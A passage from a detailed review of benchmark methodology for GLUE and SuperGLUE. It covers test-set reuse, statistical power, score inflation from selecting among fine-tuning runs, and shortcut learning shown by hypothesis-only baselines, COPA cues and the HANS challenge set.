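Dwork and colleagues proposed a reusable holdout called Thresholdout. The held-out examples stay private, and researchers can query them only through a program that compares a model's accuracy on the training set with its accuracy on the held-out set. If the two are close, within 4 points in the experiment, the program returns the training accuracy. Otherwise, it returns the held-out accuracy with a little random noise and deducts one from a budget. It stops returning results when the budget runs out. In the pure-noise experiment, this kept the analyst from fitting the held-out set.

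The method suits GLUE badly. A network that has fine-tuned on a few hundred or a few thousand examples usually scores much higher on them than on new ones, so almost every query would use up budget. The proven guarantee also requires enormous datasets. By the theorem's formula, keeping 100 answers within 5 points of the truth with 95% confidence takes more than 5 million held-out examples, even with the smallest possible budget. For 100 models fixed in advance, a standard bound requires about 1,700. RTE's development set has 277. (Dwork and colleagues do not intend the theorem's settings for direct use, and their own experiment had much looser ones.)

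The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) suggests a simpler approach, in which organisers hold several test sets and turn the old one into a development set after each round of a competition. For GLUE, that would mean paying for new labels, and new scores would not be directly comparable with earlier ones.

### What happened to heavily reused test sets

The worst-case theory describes what could happen to a reused set, perhaps when a researcher is trying to exploit it. The best evidence on what happens in practice comes from image recognition, where researchers tested models on the same few datasets for about a decade.

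Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a smaller image collection, by following the original procedures as closely as they could. They modeled the new ImageNet test set on the development set, because most papers used that set both to develop models and to report results. This makes ImageNet a close parallel to GLUE.

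Every model did worse on the new images, with accuracy falling by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. Recht and colleagues separate three possible causes: chance, adaptation to the old test set, and a difference in difficulty between the old and new images. With 10,000 new ImageNet images, chance could explain only a point or two.

To separate the other two causes, Recht and colleagues compared models from different years. Recent models had more opportunity to adapt to the old test sets, so they should have lost the most accuracy if adaptation were the main cause, but they lost less than older models. The best CIFAR-10 model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, while a method from before modern neural networks fell from 85.6% to 73.1%. Each extra point of accuracy on the old test set corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new one for CIFAR-10 and about 1.1 for ImageNet. The models'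 ranking hardly changed. Recht and colleagues conclude that the new images were slightly harder, and they could recover the original ImageNet scores almost exactly by keeping only the easiest candidate images.

This is strong evidence that the progress was real, but weaker evidence that the scores were not inflated at all. If adaptation had raised every model's score by about the same amount, say one point, the comparison between old and new models would not have revealed it.

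Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, avoided the problem of difficulty by studying more than 100 Kaggle competitions. Teams could repeatedly check their systems against one held-out set during a competition, but a different set, used once, decided the final ranking. The study found little evidence of substantial overfitting. Many researchers had not expected this, and the position paper *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) records that its authors were "deeply surprised".

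Several things probably limit overfitting to a reused held-out set. Mania and colleagues point to the similarity between models. On ImageNet's 50,000 images, a standard bound allows about 257,000 models, fixed in advance, before the risk that any score is more than one point off exceeds 5%. Accounting for the similarity makes this number about four times larger. Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers often behave as if the Ladder were in place. If they use the held-out set only to check whether the latest model clearly beats the previous best, they learn little from it. There is also theoretical evidence that overfitting to a reused set is harder when a task has many possible labels.

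Only some of this carries over to GLUE and SuperGLUE. The models tested on them are also similar to one another, but most of the tasks have just two labels, and the development sets are far smaller. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021), which proposes a way to estimate overfitting to test data, treats the non-adaptive case as of little concern because machine-learning test sets typically have at least 10,000 examples. In GLUE and SuperGLUE, only the QQP and ReCoRD development sets are that large. On RTE's 277 examples, even a single model fixed in advance has only about a 40% chance of scoring within one percentage point of its true accuracy.

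Development and test scores on SQuAD match closely, which is direct evidence for language tasks, but again from a larger dataset. Card and colleagues found that this match extends to comparisons between systems. Among 144 systems submitted to SQuAD 2.0, which has 8,862 test questions, the difference between two systems' development scores had a correlation of 0.99 with the difference between their test scores.

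Choosing a bad model is a separate risk from publishing an inflated score. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) examines how often a search over settings ends with a choice that does worse on new data than an earlier one would have. This happened in about 40% of the tuning runs, which is a reason for care.

### Whether the test sets could show the claimed gains

Noise also limits what a comparison between two models can show. The power of a comparison is the probability that it detects a true difference of a given size. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true difference that can be detected on a test set with a chosen probability, by convention 80%.

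The usual significance test for two models that answer the same questions is McNemar's. It ignores the questions that both models get right or both get wrong, and tests whether one model wins more of the rest than chance would explain. In an example from Card and colleagues, only the new model is right on 6% of questions and only the old one on 4%, so the new model is truly 2 points better. With 500 questions, the test has only a 25% chance of detecting this difference. When it does, the measured gain is on average 1.9 times the true one, because the difference usually reaches significance only in samples that exaggerate it. With 2,000 questions, the chance of detecting it is close to 80%.

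Card and colleagues calculated the minimum detectable effect for each GLUE task scored by accuracy, using the best leaderboard scores from May 2020 and their formula for agreement between systems. They also collected the gains claimed in 14 papers. All figures in the table are percentage points on the test sets.

| Task | Minimum detectable effect | Average claimed gain |
|---|---:|---:|
| WNLI | 5.26 | 1.72 |
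| MRPC | 1.62 | 0.63 |
| SST-2 | 1.02 | 0.57 |
| RTE | 1.23 | 3.89 |
| QNLI | 0.55 | 1.31 |
| MNLI, matched | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| MNLI, mismatched | 0.68 | 1.29 |
| QQP | 0.11 | 0.36 |

On WNLI, MRPC and SST-2, the average claimed gain was too small to detect reliably with the test set. The averages also overstate the gains in later papers, since they include large early ones such as BERT's. For MRPC, a second formula based on past results predicted that the next record would improve on the last by only 0.03 points. Card and colleagues suggested either no longer using MRPC and SST-2 to compare the best models or enlarging the two test sets.

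They also estimated that only 46% of 57 past claims of improvement on GLUE came from comparisons with adequate power, and that about 51% of the claimed improvements would have been statistically significant. Most of the papers had not reported a significance test. The exact percentages are uncertain because they are predictions from the fitted formulas, not results of new tests of the original systems. The estimates describe the period when researchers were still competing for GLUE records.

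Small gains are much harder to detect on the development sets. Applying the same method to RTE's 277 development examples raises the minimum detectable effect from 1.23 points to about 4.5, or 12 to 13 answers. RTE's average claimed gain of 3.89 points, the largest in the table, is still below that minimum. For MRPC's 408 development examples, the minimum is about 3.6 points, nearly six times the average claimed gain.

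Those calculations assume that the researcher fixed both models before looking at the data. Suppose the researcher picks the best of ten equally good versions on RTE's development set, then compares it on the same examples with an equally good baseline that had only one attempt. With the 91% agreement used earlier, the new model would come out significantly better about 14% of the time, although the test's nominal rate for such a false win is 2.5%. If the baseline also gets ten attempts, selection inflates both scores equally on average.

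## Experiments that measure the inflation from choosing on the reported data

Choosing the best of 30 equally good models should inflate the winner's score by about 2.6 points on a set the size of RTE's development set, if the models make largely the same mistakes. Researchers can test this prediction by training many models, picking the one that scores best on some examples, and scoring it again on other examples. Several groups have fine-tuned hundreds or thousands of models on GLUE tasks, but not all kept separate examples for the second score.

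### The best of 625 runs

Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020), in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, fine-tuned the larger BERT model 2,100 times, changing only the random seeds. One seed set the starting weights of the classifier on top of BERT (2,048 of the model's 340 million parameters), and the other set the order of the training examples. They tried every combination of 25 seeds of each kind on RTE, MRPC and CoLA (625 runs per task) and of 15 seeds of each kind on SST-2 (225 runs). Every run used the same learning rate and batch size and made three passes through the training data.

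The table sets their best development-set scores beside two earlier published scores for the same model and the published score of RoBERTa.

| Task | BERT, published | BERT, best run | RoBERTa, published |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MRPC | 88.0, 90.7 | 91.4 | 90.9 |
| RTE | 70.0, 70.4 | 77.3 | 86.6 |
| CoLA | 60.6, 62.1 | 67.6 | 68.0 |
| SST-2 | 92.5, 93.2 | 95.1 | 96.4 |

On RTE, the best run answered 214 of the 277 questions correctly, 19 more than the 195 that give a score of 70.4%. On MRPC, lucky random seeds were enough for BERT to outscore RoBERTa, even though RoBERTa was pretrained for longer.

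These results show how far selection can raise a development-set score, but not what the winning run would score on new examples, because Dodge and colleagues scored their models only on the development sets. The run that scored 77.3 may be better than the other 624, or it may be an ordinary run that happened to do well on these 277 questions.

Du and Nguyen (2023), in *Measuring the Instability of Fine-Tuning*, later fine-tuned the same BERT model on RTE with ten seeds and found that two runs gave different answers to 13.8% of the questions on average. At that rate, the noise that runs don't share has a standard deviation of √(0.138 / (2 × 277)), or 1.6 points, on 277 questions, and the best of 625 equally good runs would score roughly 4.9 points above its true accuracy. Luck could therefore account for most of the seven-point gain.

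Some of the gain may still be real. One set of starting weights had the best average on both CoLA and RTE, the second best on MRPC and the third best on SST-2. The four development sets share no examples, so this would be unlikely if starting weights made no difference. But good starting weights may mainly make a run less likely to fail, which would raise the average more than the best score.

Dodge and colleagues also report that the best and worst seeds differ significantly on every task. This claim has a version of the same problem, because they chose the two seeds after seeing the scores but tested them as if they had chosen them in advance. There are 300 possible pairs among 25 seeds and 105 among 15. Multiplying each p-value by the number of pairs, a strict correction, leaves only two of the eight comparisons significant.

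The expected best score was still rising at the largest number of runs on all four tasks. It was also higher when the researchers scored each model ten times per pass through the training data instead of once at the end. For RTE, that gives up to 18,750 scores on the same 277 questions.

### Holding back half of the development set

Zhang and colleagues had held back half of each development set, so they could check the selected models on that half. They used their 50 runs of BERT on each task to simulate researchers who train different numbers of models. To simulate training ten, for example, they drew ten of the 50 models at random with replacement, kept the one with the best development score, and recorded its held-out score. They repeated this 1,000 times for each number of models.

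The winner's development score rose steadily with the budget. Its held-out score rose at first and then, with too many runs, began to fall. Zhang and colleagues recommend five or ten runs.

The gap between the two curves is the inflation, and the evidence that it grows is solid. The evidence that true accuracy falls is weaker. With a very large budget, this simulation nearly always picks the model with the best development score of the 50, so the end of the held-out curve depends on how that one model did on the held-out half, which for RTE is only 139 questions. If all the models' scores are equally noisy, a higher development score should never predict a lower true accuracy, and the held-out curve should level off. Extra runs beyond the first few probably waste computing time more than they harm the model.

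The first few runs helped so much because many runs failed outright. In one version of the experiment, 48% of the RTE runs scored below 55%, which is close to chance. Zhang and colleagues traced most of these failures to a step that BERT's developers had left out of the Adam optimiser.

Adam keeps two running averages for each parameter. One is of the gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change that would reduce the error, and the other is of the gradient's square. It divides the first average by the square root of the second to decide how far to move. Both averages start at zero, so they are too small early in training, and the standard algorithm corrects for this. Without the correction, the move at step *t* is too large by a factor of

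(1 − 0.9ᵗ) / √(1 − 0.999ᵗ).

The factor is 6.5 at step 10 and 3.2 at step 100. Three passes through RTE take about 234 steps with the batch size that Zhang and colleagues used, and the factor is still 2.2 at the last step. On MNLI, training runs for tens of thousands of steps, and the factor is close to 1 for nearly all of them. This fits their finding that the correction made no difference on MNLI but greatly reduced the spread of results on the small tasks.

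If 48% of runs fail, the chance that five runs all fail is 2.5%. A researcher who tries five will therefore almost certainly have a working model, and further runs mostly add candidates that differ by noise. Dodge and colleagues also used the uncorrected optimiser, so some of the large spread in their results came from the same fault.

Even with the corrected optimiser and five passes instead of three, Du and Nguyen still found that results varied between random seeds, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points on RTE, 1.2 on MRPC and 5.5 on CoLA. They list other proposed explanations for the instability, including too few training steps, top layers too specialised for the pretraining task, and a tendency to forget what the model learned in pretraining. Their results count somewhat against the last of these, since two remedies for forgetting did not reliably make training more stable.

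### When more examples go to choosing than to training

The inflation from choosing on development data is especially hard to see in few-shot learning, where a model learns a task from perhaps 32 labelled examples. Some few-shot methods tune their settings on a development set many times larger. Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, tested how such methods perform when their settings are chosen using only the few training examples.

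Perez and colleagues tested ADAPET, then the leading few-shot method on SuperGLUE. ADAPET's developers had used development data to choose when to stop training and how many words to hide in an auxiliary fill-in-the-blank exercise. Perez and colleagues tried four values of each setting, or 16 combinations, on four different sets of 32 training examples per task.

The best combinations, chosen on the development sets, averaged 77.2 on SuperGLUE. When Perez and colleagues instead chose by cross-validation, which trains on part of the 32 examples, tests on the rest, and rotates the parts, the average fell to 73.0. A related method that tests on each part after training only on the earlier ones gave 73.4. The mean of all 16 combinations was 73.9, so choosing with 32 examples was no better than choosing at random. At 73.0 or 73.4, ADAPET falls below two earlier methods, PET (74.1) and its iterated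 version (76.8).

Part of the drop of about four points is inflation, because Perez and colleagues chose the best combinations on the same development sets that gave the 77.2. The rest is a real loss of information, because a researcher with hundreds of labelled examples can find better settings than one with 32. The share due to inflation differs by task. On BoolQ, which has a large development set, the best combination beat the average one by 1.9 points, and most of that is probably real. On RTE the difference was 5.9 points, but picking the best of 16 equally good models would produce nearly 3 points of inflation at the rate of disagreement that Du and Nguyen measured for BERT.

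Extra labeled examples for model selection can also change which method looks better. *Making Pre-trained Language Models Better Few-shot Learners* (2020) compared ordinary fine-tuning on a few MRPC examples with fine-tuning that uses a prompt, a short text that presents the task to the model. With no development set, ordinary fine-tuning scored 77.8 and the prompt method scored 70.2. With a development set ten times as large as the training set, the prompt method scored higher, at 80.9 against 79.6. A fair comparison of few-shot methods therefore has to count the examples used for model selection, as Perez and colleagues recommend.

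Schick and Schütze (2021) replied in *True Few-Shot Learning with Prompts* that PET can do well without a development set because it combines prompts instead of picking one. They wrote 23 prompts for each of three text-classification datasets, trained a model on each prompt, and then trained a final classifier on new text that the models had labeled together. This classifier did better than even the best single prompt. They left out GLUE and SuperGLUE, which they considered too unlike real applications, so the result doesn't show how PET would compare with a retuned ADAPET on those benchmarks. Perez and colleagues doubt that anyone designed such elaborate methods without ever looking at development scores.

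### Two ways to choose from the same 30 models

Fregonara and colleagues measured the inflation most directly, with a design that isolates the effect of choosing. For each run, they pooled a task's public examples and drew a training set as large as the pool, at random and with replacement. This left about 37% of the examples undrawn, which they split into two equal halves of about 509 examples each for RTE.

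Next they drew 30 random combinations of learning rate, number of passes (two to ten), random seed and two other quantities, and fine-tuned a model with each. They picked the model that scored best on the first half and the model that scored best on the second half, then compared the two models' scores on the second half. The difference is how much choosing on the reported data inflates the score. They did this 30 times for each of eight pretrained models, including BERT, RoBERTa and a small DeBERTa, on each of RTE, MRPC and CoLA. Including the runs on two image datasets, they trained 36,000 models.

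The two halves are random and of equal size, so a model picked on one is on average as good as a model picked on the other. The average difference therefore estimates the inflation. In a check on one of the image datasets, the models picked in the two ways scored nearly the same on 2,000 new images, 86.16% and 86.12%.

| Task | Examples in the reported half | Added by choosing on it, range over eight models | Mean |
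|---|---:|---:|---:|
| RTE | 509 | 1.3 to 2.8 | 1.8 |
| MRPC | 750 | 1.0 to 1.6 | 1.3 |
| CoLA | 1,763 | 0.2 to 0.9 | 0.6 |

All the figures are in points of accuracy, even for CoLA, whose official metric is Matthews correlation. Near the accuracies in this experiment, one point of accuracy on CoLA corresponds to more than two points of Matthews correlation, so the 0.6 would be about 1.5 on that scale.

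The inflation is smaller where the reported half is larger, as expected statistically. The official development sets are smaller than these halves. If inflation is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples, the same search on the official sets would add about 2.4 points on RTE, 1.7 on MRPC and 0.8 on CoLA. The RTE figure is close to the predicted 2.6.

Fregonara and colleagues call the effect real but mild, mainly because it is usually smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. On 35 of the 40 pairs of model and dataset, the mean gain was below the standard deviation of the score of the model chosen without the reported data. This comparison understates the problem, because random variation averages out over repeated runs and the inflation does not. Over 30 runs on RTE, the random error in the mean falls to about 0.4 points, while the inflation stays at 1.8.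 The inflation is also large compared with the gains that researchers claim. On MRPC it is 1.3 points, about twice the average improvement of 0.63 points in the papers that Card and colleagues collected.

The figures from Fregonara and colleagues show that choosing among settings inflates scores far less than training on the reported data does. When they trained models directly on the reported half of the GLUE tasks, accuracy on that half reached 99% to 100%. Choosing among 30 settings closed at most a tenth of the gap between an uninflated score and that accuracy.

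Only part of the inflation comes from lucky seeds. In an analysis of what explained the gain on the three GLUE tasks, the seed accounted for 18% to 23% of the total importance and the learning rate for 24% to 32%. A researcher who fixes the seed but tunes everything else on the reported data will still inflate the score.

### Inflated scores and stable rankings

Leaderboard readers may care more about which model is better than about a model's exact score. If selection raises every score by the same amount, the ranking does not change.

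The ranking of the models mostly held in this experiment. When the reported half was used for choosing with all eight models, their order by average score on RTE was the same as when it was used with none. One neighbouring pair swapped places on MRPC and another on CoLA, and the models in each pair were within 0.3 points of each other. The best model on each of the three tasks stayed the same.

The ranking often changed when only one model had an inflated score. Fregonara and colleagues gave each model in turn its inflated score and left the other seven with uninflated ones. In 14 of the 24 combinations of model and GLUE task, the favoured model overtook at least one other model. On MRPC, for example, BERT's uninflated average of 82.3 put it seventh. Its inflated average of 83.8 would have put it fifth, ahead of two models whose uninflated averages were slightly higher than its own.

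Published tables can mislead because a paper may tune its own method on the development set and copy a competitor's score from a study that used separate data for tuning and reporting. Fregonara and colleagues agree that such comparisons are unfair. They argue that comparing models that were all tuned on the reported data is reasonable, as long as researchers disclose the tuning.

That argument depends on selection helping every method by a similar amount. The eight models in their experiment are closely related, and all were fine-tuned in the same way with the same range of settings. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Parameter-Efficient Tuning*, compared methods that differed more and found that the gains from selection varied much more.

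Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a small RoBERTa on RTE in five ways. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts the whole model, while the other four methods train only a small fraction of the parameters. Adapter inserts small trainable layers, LoRA learns a compact update to the existing weights, BitFit adjusts only the constant terms, and prefix tuning adds trainable vectors at each layer. They split the development set in half and reported on the second half. They decided when to stop training by accuracy on either the first half or the second, with 20 runs in each case.

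| Method | Stopped on the other half | Stopped on the reported half | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 79.3 | 79.6 | +0.3 |
| Adapter | 76.6 | 78.4 | +1.9 |
| LoRA | 75.1 | 77.7 | +2.6 |
| BitFit | 66.8 | 68.2 | +1.4 |
| Prefix tuning | 57.8 | 67.2 | +9.4 |

They chose only the stopping point on the reported half, which added 9.4 points to prefix tuning's score and almost nothing to ordinary fine-tuning's. Prefix tuning trained unstably on this task and often did little better than guessing, so it gained the most from stopping at its best score. The size of its gain is uncertain because its scores varied by 11 points from run to run, but the gain is more than three times its standard error.

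The five methods rank in the same order in both columns, which supports Fregonara and colleagues up to a point. But the gap between ordinary fine-tuning and prefix tuning shrinks from 21 points to 12, and the gap matters more than the order to someone deciding whether a method that trains fewer parameters is good enough. The order can also change when methods are tested under different protocols. According to Chen and colleagues, several papers on adapters and prompt-based methods stopped training on the reported data, while the LoRA and BitFit papers used separate data for stopping and reporting. In Chen's RTE results, mixing these protocols would put prefix tuning at 67.2, just ahead of BitFit at 66.8, though BitFit leads by nine points when both stop on the half that isn't reported.

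### How far the reassuring result extends

Fregonara and colleagues limit their conclusion to random search with a modest budget. This limit matters because they drew all 30 settings before seeing any scores, which rules out the adaptive reuse that Dwork and colleagues studied. They also scored each finished model only once on each half, whereas RoBERTa's developers chose each run's stopping point by its development score, which gave them many more chances to select a score that was high by luck.

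Every model in the experiment also had the same 30 attempts. In practice, developers usually spend more effort on a new method than on the methods they compare it with. Luck raises the best score from 30 versions more than the best score from five, and on average it doesn't raise the score of a baseline run once with default settings. Tuning every method on the reported data is therefore fair only if each gets a similar amount of tuning.

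The stable rankings are also averages over 30 random divisions of the data, while a published comparison normally uses one fixed development set. The order was much less stable in single runs. Within a run, choosing all eight models on the reported half changed the order of an average of 2.5 of the 28 pairs of models on RTE and 3.6 on MRPC. Honest tuning doesn't solve this, because two honest runs on different divisions ordered an average of 5.2 pairs differently on RTE and 7.2 on MRPC. For models this close together, the choice of examples affected the order more than the choice of protocol did.

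Fregonara and colleagues tested only three small GLUE tasks. The inflation should be much smaller on large tasks such as QQP and MNLI, so the results overstate it for GLUE as a whole. They understate it for SuperGLUE, where the development sets of CB, COPA and WSC are far smaller than any of the halves in this experiment and the same search could plausibly add several points.

The new divisions can't reproduce the effect of years of reuse. Each run drew a fresh reported half, so nobody had tuned anything on it, whereas hundreds of groups have compared their methods on the same 277 RTE questions. The pool includes those 277 questions, which may have influenced the design of the eight pretrained models and their recommended settings. Any advantage from that history would raise the honest and inflated scores alike, so the difference between them would not show it. Measuring it would require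 newly written and labelled questions, like the new images that Recht and colleagues collected for ImageNet.

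## Tests of whether models solve the tasks by shortcuts

Even an uninflated score may be weak evidence of understanding. Test examples usually come from the same source as the training examples, so a surface feature that happens to correlate with a label in the training set also does so in the test set. A model that learns such a feature, or shortcut, can score well without the ability the task's designers meant to test.

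Researchers look for shortcuts in two main ways. The first is to remove a part of the input that is needed to answer properly. If a model still does better than guessing, the rest of the input must contain cues to the answer. The second is to build a challenge set, in which a known shortcut gives the wrong answer, and see whether the model fails. Both methods recall the case of Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to understand spoken questions. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that Hans was responding to the questioners' facial expressions and could not answer without seeing a face.

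### Entailment without the premise

Whether a hypothesis follows from a premise should depend on both sentences. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on only the hypotheses from MNLI and from SNLI, an older entailment dataset that GLUE's organisers recommended as extra training data. The classifier, which treats a sentence as a collection of words and word pairs, correctly labelled 67.0% of SNLI's test examples and 53.9% of MNLI's matched ones. Always giving the most common label would score about 35% on either.

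The cues come from the way people wrote the data. A crowd worker saw a premise and had to write one hypothesis that followed from it, one that might be true and one that could not be true. A worker can do this quickly by using a more general word for entailment (for example, replacing "guitar" with "instrument"), adding a reason or purpose for a neutral hypothesis, and often by using "nobody" or "never" for a contradiction. The instructions may have encouraged some of these habits. Their example turned two dogs in a field into "animals outdoors", and "animal" and "outdoors" are among the words most strongly associated with entailment in SNLI.

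No single word predicts the label for many examples. In MNLI, none of the five words most strongly tied to contradiction occurs in more than 8% of the contradictions. The classifier does well by combining many weak clues. Hypothesis length is another clue, mostly in SNLI, where neutral hypotheses tend to be long and entailed ones short.

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same kind of test with a neural network on ten entailment datasets. Given only the hypotheses, the network scored higher on six of them than always guessing the most common label would. It reached 69.0% on SNLI's test set and 55.5% on MNLI's matched development set. Poliak and colleagues also used MNLI's development accuracy to adjust the training, but the set has nearly 10,000 examples, so this can't have raised the score much. On a dataset about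 the roles that people and things play in events, the network scored 86.6% without the premises, higher than the best published result for any system (80.6%).

These results show that cues exist, but a model that receives both sentences might not rely on them. To test this, Gururangan and colleagues divided the test examples into easy ones, which the hypothesis-only classifier got right, and hard ones, which it got wrong. They then retrained three strong entailment models of the time on complete examples. The best of the three scored 77.0% on MNLI's matched test set, with 87.6% on the easy examples and 64.1% on the hard ones. On SNLI it scored 93.4% on the easy examples and 72.7% on the hard ones.

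The hard examples are the ones the hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong, so a model that gets 64.1% of them right must be using the premise or some subtler cue. That figure may understate the model's ability, because the cues in a hard example often point to a wrong label. The 23-point gap is only a rough measure of reliance on cues, because some of the easy examples would be easy without them.

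Gururangan and colleagues point out that deleting the easy examples would not solve the problem. Removing every contradiction that contains "no" would make the word a sign of the other two labels. Many easy examples are also good ones, because a model should learn, for instance, that a dog is an animal.

Examples written by a language model also contain these cues. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) trained a BERT classifier on SNLI's human-written hypotheses alone. The classifier scored 72% on SNLI and 88% on examples written by OpenAI's GPT-4, so GPT-4's hypotheses contained cues that were similar to the crowd workers' and easier to detect.

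Another remedy is to ask people for examples that fool a current model. *Adversarial NLI* (2019) collected a dataset this way, in three rounds against successively stronger models. After training on this dataset alone, RoBERTa scored 43.3% and 43.0% on the last two rounds, and a version that received only the hypotheses scored 42.6% and 41.5%. The examples were evidently so difficult for RoBERTa that seeing the premise as well raised its score by only about a point.

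### Cue words in COPA and hand-written rules

Even COPA's hand-written choices between two causes or effects contain cues to the right answer. *When Choosing Plausible Alternatives, Clever Hans can be Clever* (2019) counted how often a word occurs in only one of the two alternatives, and how often that alternative is right. The word "a" occurs in only one alternative in 106 of the 500 training items, and that alternative is right 57.5% of the time. When only one alternative contains "the", it is right 38.8% of the time, so choosing the other alternative in such items would be right 61% of the time.

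The researchers then trained RoBERTa on the alternatives without the event that the alternatives were supposed to explain. It scored 59.6%, while guessing would score 50%. They classed 190 of the 500 test items as easy because this model got them right in all three training runs, and the other 310 as hard.

Ordinary BERT, given the complete items, scored 83.9% on the easy items and 71.9% on the hard ones. It beat an older method based on how often words occur together by 8.6 points on the easy items but only 2.9 points on the hard ones. Most of its apparent progress was therefore on items that a model could answer from the alternatives alone.

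To remove the cues, five fluent English speakers with a background in language processing wrote a mirrored version of each training item. They kept the two alternatives and changed the event so that the wrong alternative became the right one. If the original event is "The milk went sour" and the right cause is "Someone left it on the counter", the mirrored event might be "The milk was gone", with the right cause "Someone drank it". Every alternative is now right once and wrong once, so its wording alone does not predict whether it is right.

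| Model and training data | All test items | Easy | Hard |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| BERT, original | 76.5 | 83.9 | 71.9 |
| BERT, with mirrored items | 74.5 | 74.7 | 74.4 |
| RoBERTa, original | 87.7 | 91.6 | 85.3 |
| RoBERTa, with mirrored items | 89.0 | 88.9 | 89.0 |

With the mirrored items, BERT's gap between easy and hard items disappeared, and its overall score fell by 2 points, less than the spread between training runs. BERT used the cues when they were available but did nearly as well without them. RoBERTa's small gain may come from having twice as many training items, because it scored 86.1 with the original number of items from the balanced set. According to the abstract, RoBERTa does not appear to rely on cues. This is a little too generous, since on the original data RoBERTa also did significantly better on the easy items.

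*Unreasonable Effectiveness of Rule-Based Heuristics in Solving Russian SuperGLUE Tasks* (2021) applied simple hand-written rules, without machine learning, to the Russian counterpart of SuperGLUE. On the Russian version of CommitmentBank, always choosing the most common label gave a mean F1 of 0.217, while the rules reached 0.401, the best system at the time 0.452, and people 0.680. On the Russian diagnostic set, the rules had a Matthews correlation of 0.182, compared with 0.231 for the best system and 0.626 for people.

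On these two tasks, the rules achieved more than three quarters of the best system's gain over a trivial baseline. The rules' scores are probably a little high, because the researchers reported the best rule or combination of rules for each task, which would inflate the scores if they chose it using the test set. The rules did not work well on the Russian versions of COPA, MultiRC and ReCoRD, where the researchers credit the large models with having learned something about Russian.

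### Word overlap in HANS

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, guessed that a model trained on MNLI would learn to predict entailment when every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. In MNLI's training set, the hypothesis follows in 2,158 such examples and does not in 261. In 133 of those 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, so a model could handle them with a separate rule about "not". That leaves 128 clear counterexamples among 392,702 training examples.

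Their challenge set, HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), targets three versions of this shortcut. A model might assume that a premise entails:

- any hypothesis made of its words, so that "The pilot thanked the nurse" would entail "The nurse thanked the pilot";
- any unbroken stretch of its words, so that "The nurse near the pilot laughed" would entail "The pilot laughed";
- any complete phrase or clause in it, so that "If the pilot left, the nurse laughed" would entail "The pilot left".

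All three conclusions are wrong. For each version of the shortcut, McCoy and colleagues wrote five templates in which it gives the right answer and five in which it gives the wrong one. They generated 1,000 sentence pairs from each template, 30,000 in all, and counted both "neutral" and "contradiction" as "not entailment".

They then fine-tuned the smaller BERT model on MNLI, where it scored 84%. The table gives its accuracy on HANS in per cent. Guessing would score 50 in every cell.

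| Shortcut | Pairs where it is right | Pairs where it is wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| Any words from the premise | 95 | 16 |
| Any unbroken stretch | 99 | 4 |
| Any complete phrase or clause | 98 | 16 |

BERT answered "entailment" almost every time. When the hypothesis swapped the premise's subject and object, BERT was right on 0% of the pairs. Three older models, with MNLI scores of 67% to 77%, did about as badly or worse on most of the pairs where the shortcut fails.

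HANS could be called unfair because its sentences are odd and the models had not been trained on such cases. To reduce this problem, McCoy and colleagues used only verbs that occur at least 50 times in MNLI in the relevant constructions. They also tested people on HANS. Three linguists scored 97% on average. Crowd workers scored 76%, well below the 92% that Nangia and Bowman had measured for such workers on MNLI, so HANS is harder for people too. But the crowd workers were about as accurate when the answer was "entailment" (75%) as when it was not (77%), which shows that their mistakes, unlike BERT's, did not come from the shortcut.

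The researchers also added 30,000 new sentence pairs with the same structures as HANS to MNLI's training set, an increase of about 8%. BERT's accuracy on HANS then rose to 100% in all six cells. BERT was evidently capable of telling subjects from objects, but MNLI's original training set had rarely required it to.

After the extra training, BERT's score on the MNLI test set rose only from 84.1% to 84.4%, so a researcher with only that score could not have told which version of BERT followed the shortcut. This is the strongest evidence in the study that a model can get a good GLUE score and still have a basic misunderstanding of English sentences. The success of the extra training does not weaken that evidence.

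It is less clear how much BERT learned from the added pairs. In further runs, McCoy and colleagues withheld six of the 30 templates at a time from training and tested BERT on those. It often did well. When they withheld sentences like "The nurse said that the pilot left", it correctly rejected "The pilot left" 98% of the time, up from 22% without the added pairs. But it also became more likely to reject conclusions that do follow. It accepted "The pilot left" from "The nurse remembered that the pilot left" only 43% of the time, down from 99%. When they withheld passives such as "The nurse was thanked by the pilot", BERT was right 0% of the time, whether or not the conclusion followed.

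On pairs from an outside set of comparisons ("The cat is not nastier than the dog") where word overlap is misleading, the extra training raised BERT's accuracy from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones. The added examples made BERT rely less on the shortcut, but it remained unreliable on constructions it had not been trained on.

### Altered and replaced test data for GLUE

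HANS covers only entailment. Two later projects kept GLUE's training sets and tested models on most of its tasks. *Adversarial GLUE* (AdvGLUE; Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) altered existing examples, and *GLUE-X* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) replaced them with examples from other datasets.

For AdvGLUE, the researchers applied 14 attack methods to sentences from the development sets of SST-2, QQP, QNLI, RTE and MNLI. Some attacks replace important words with synonyms or typing errors, such as "fo01ish" for "foolish". Others rearrange the sentence or add an irrelevant web address. The researchers also included examples that people had written to be difficult, including some from Adversarial NLI.

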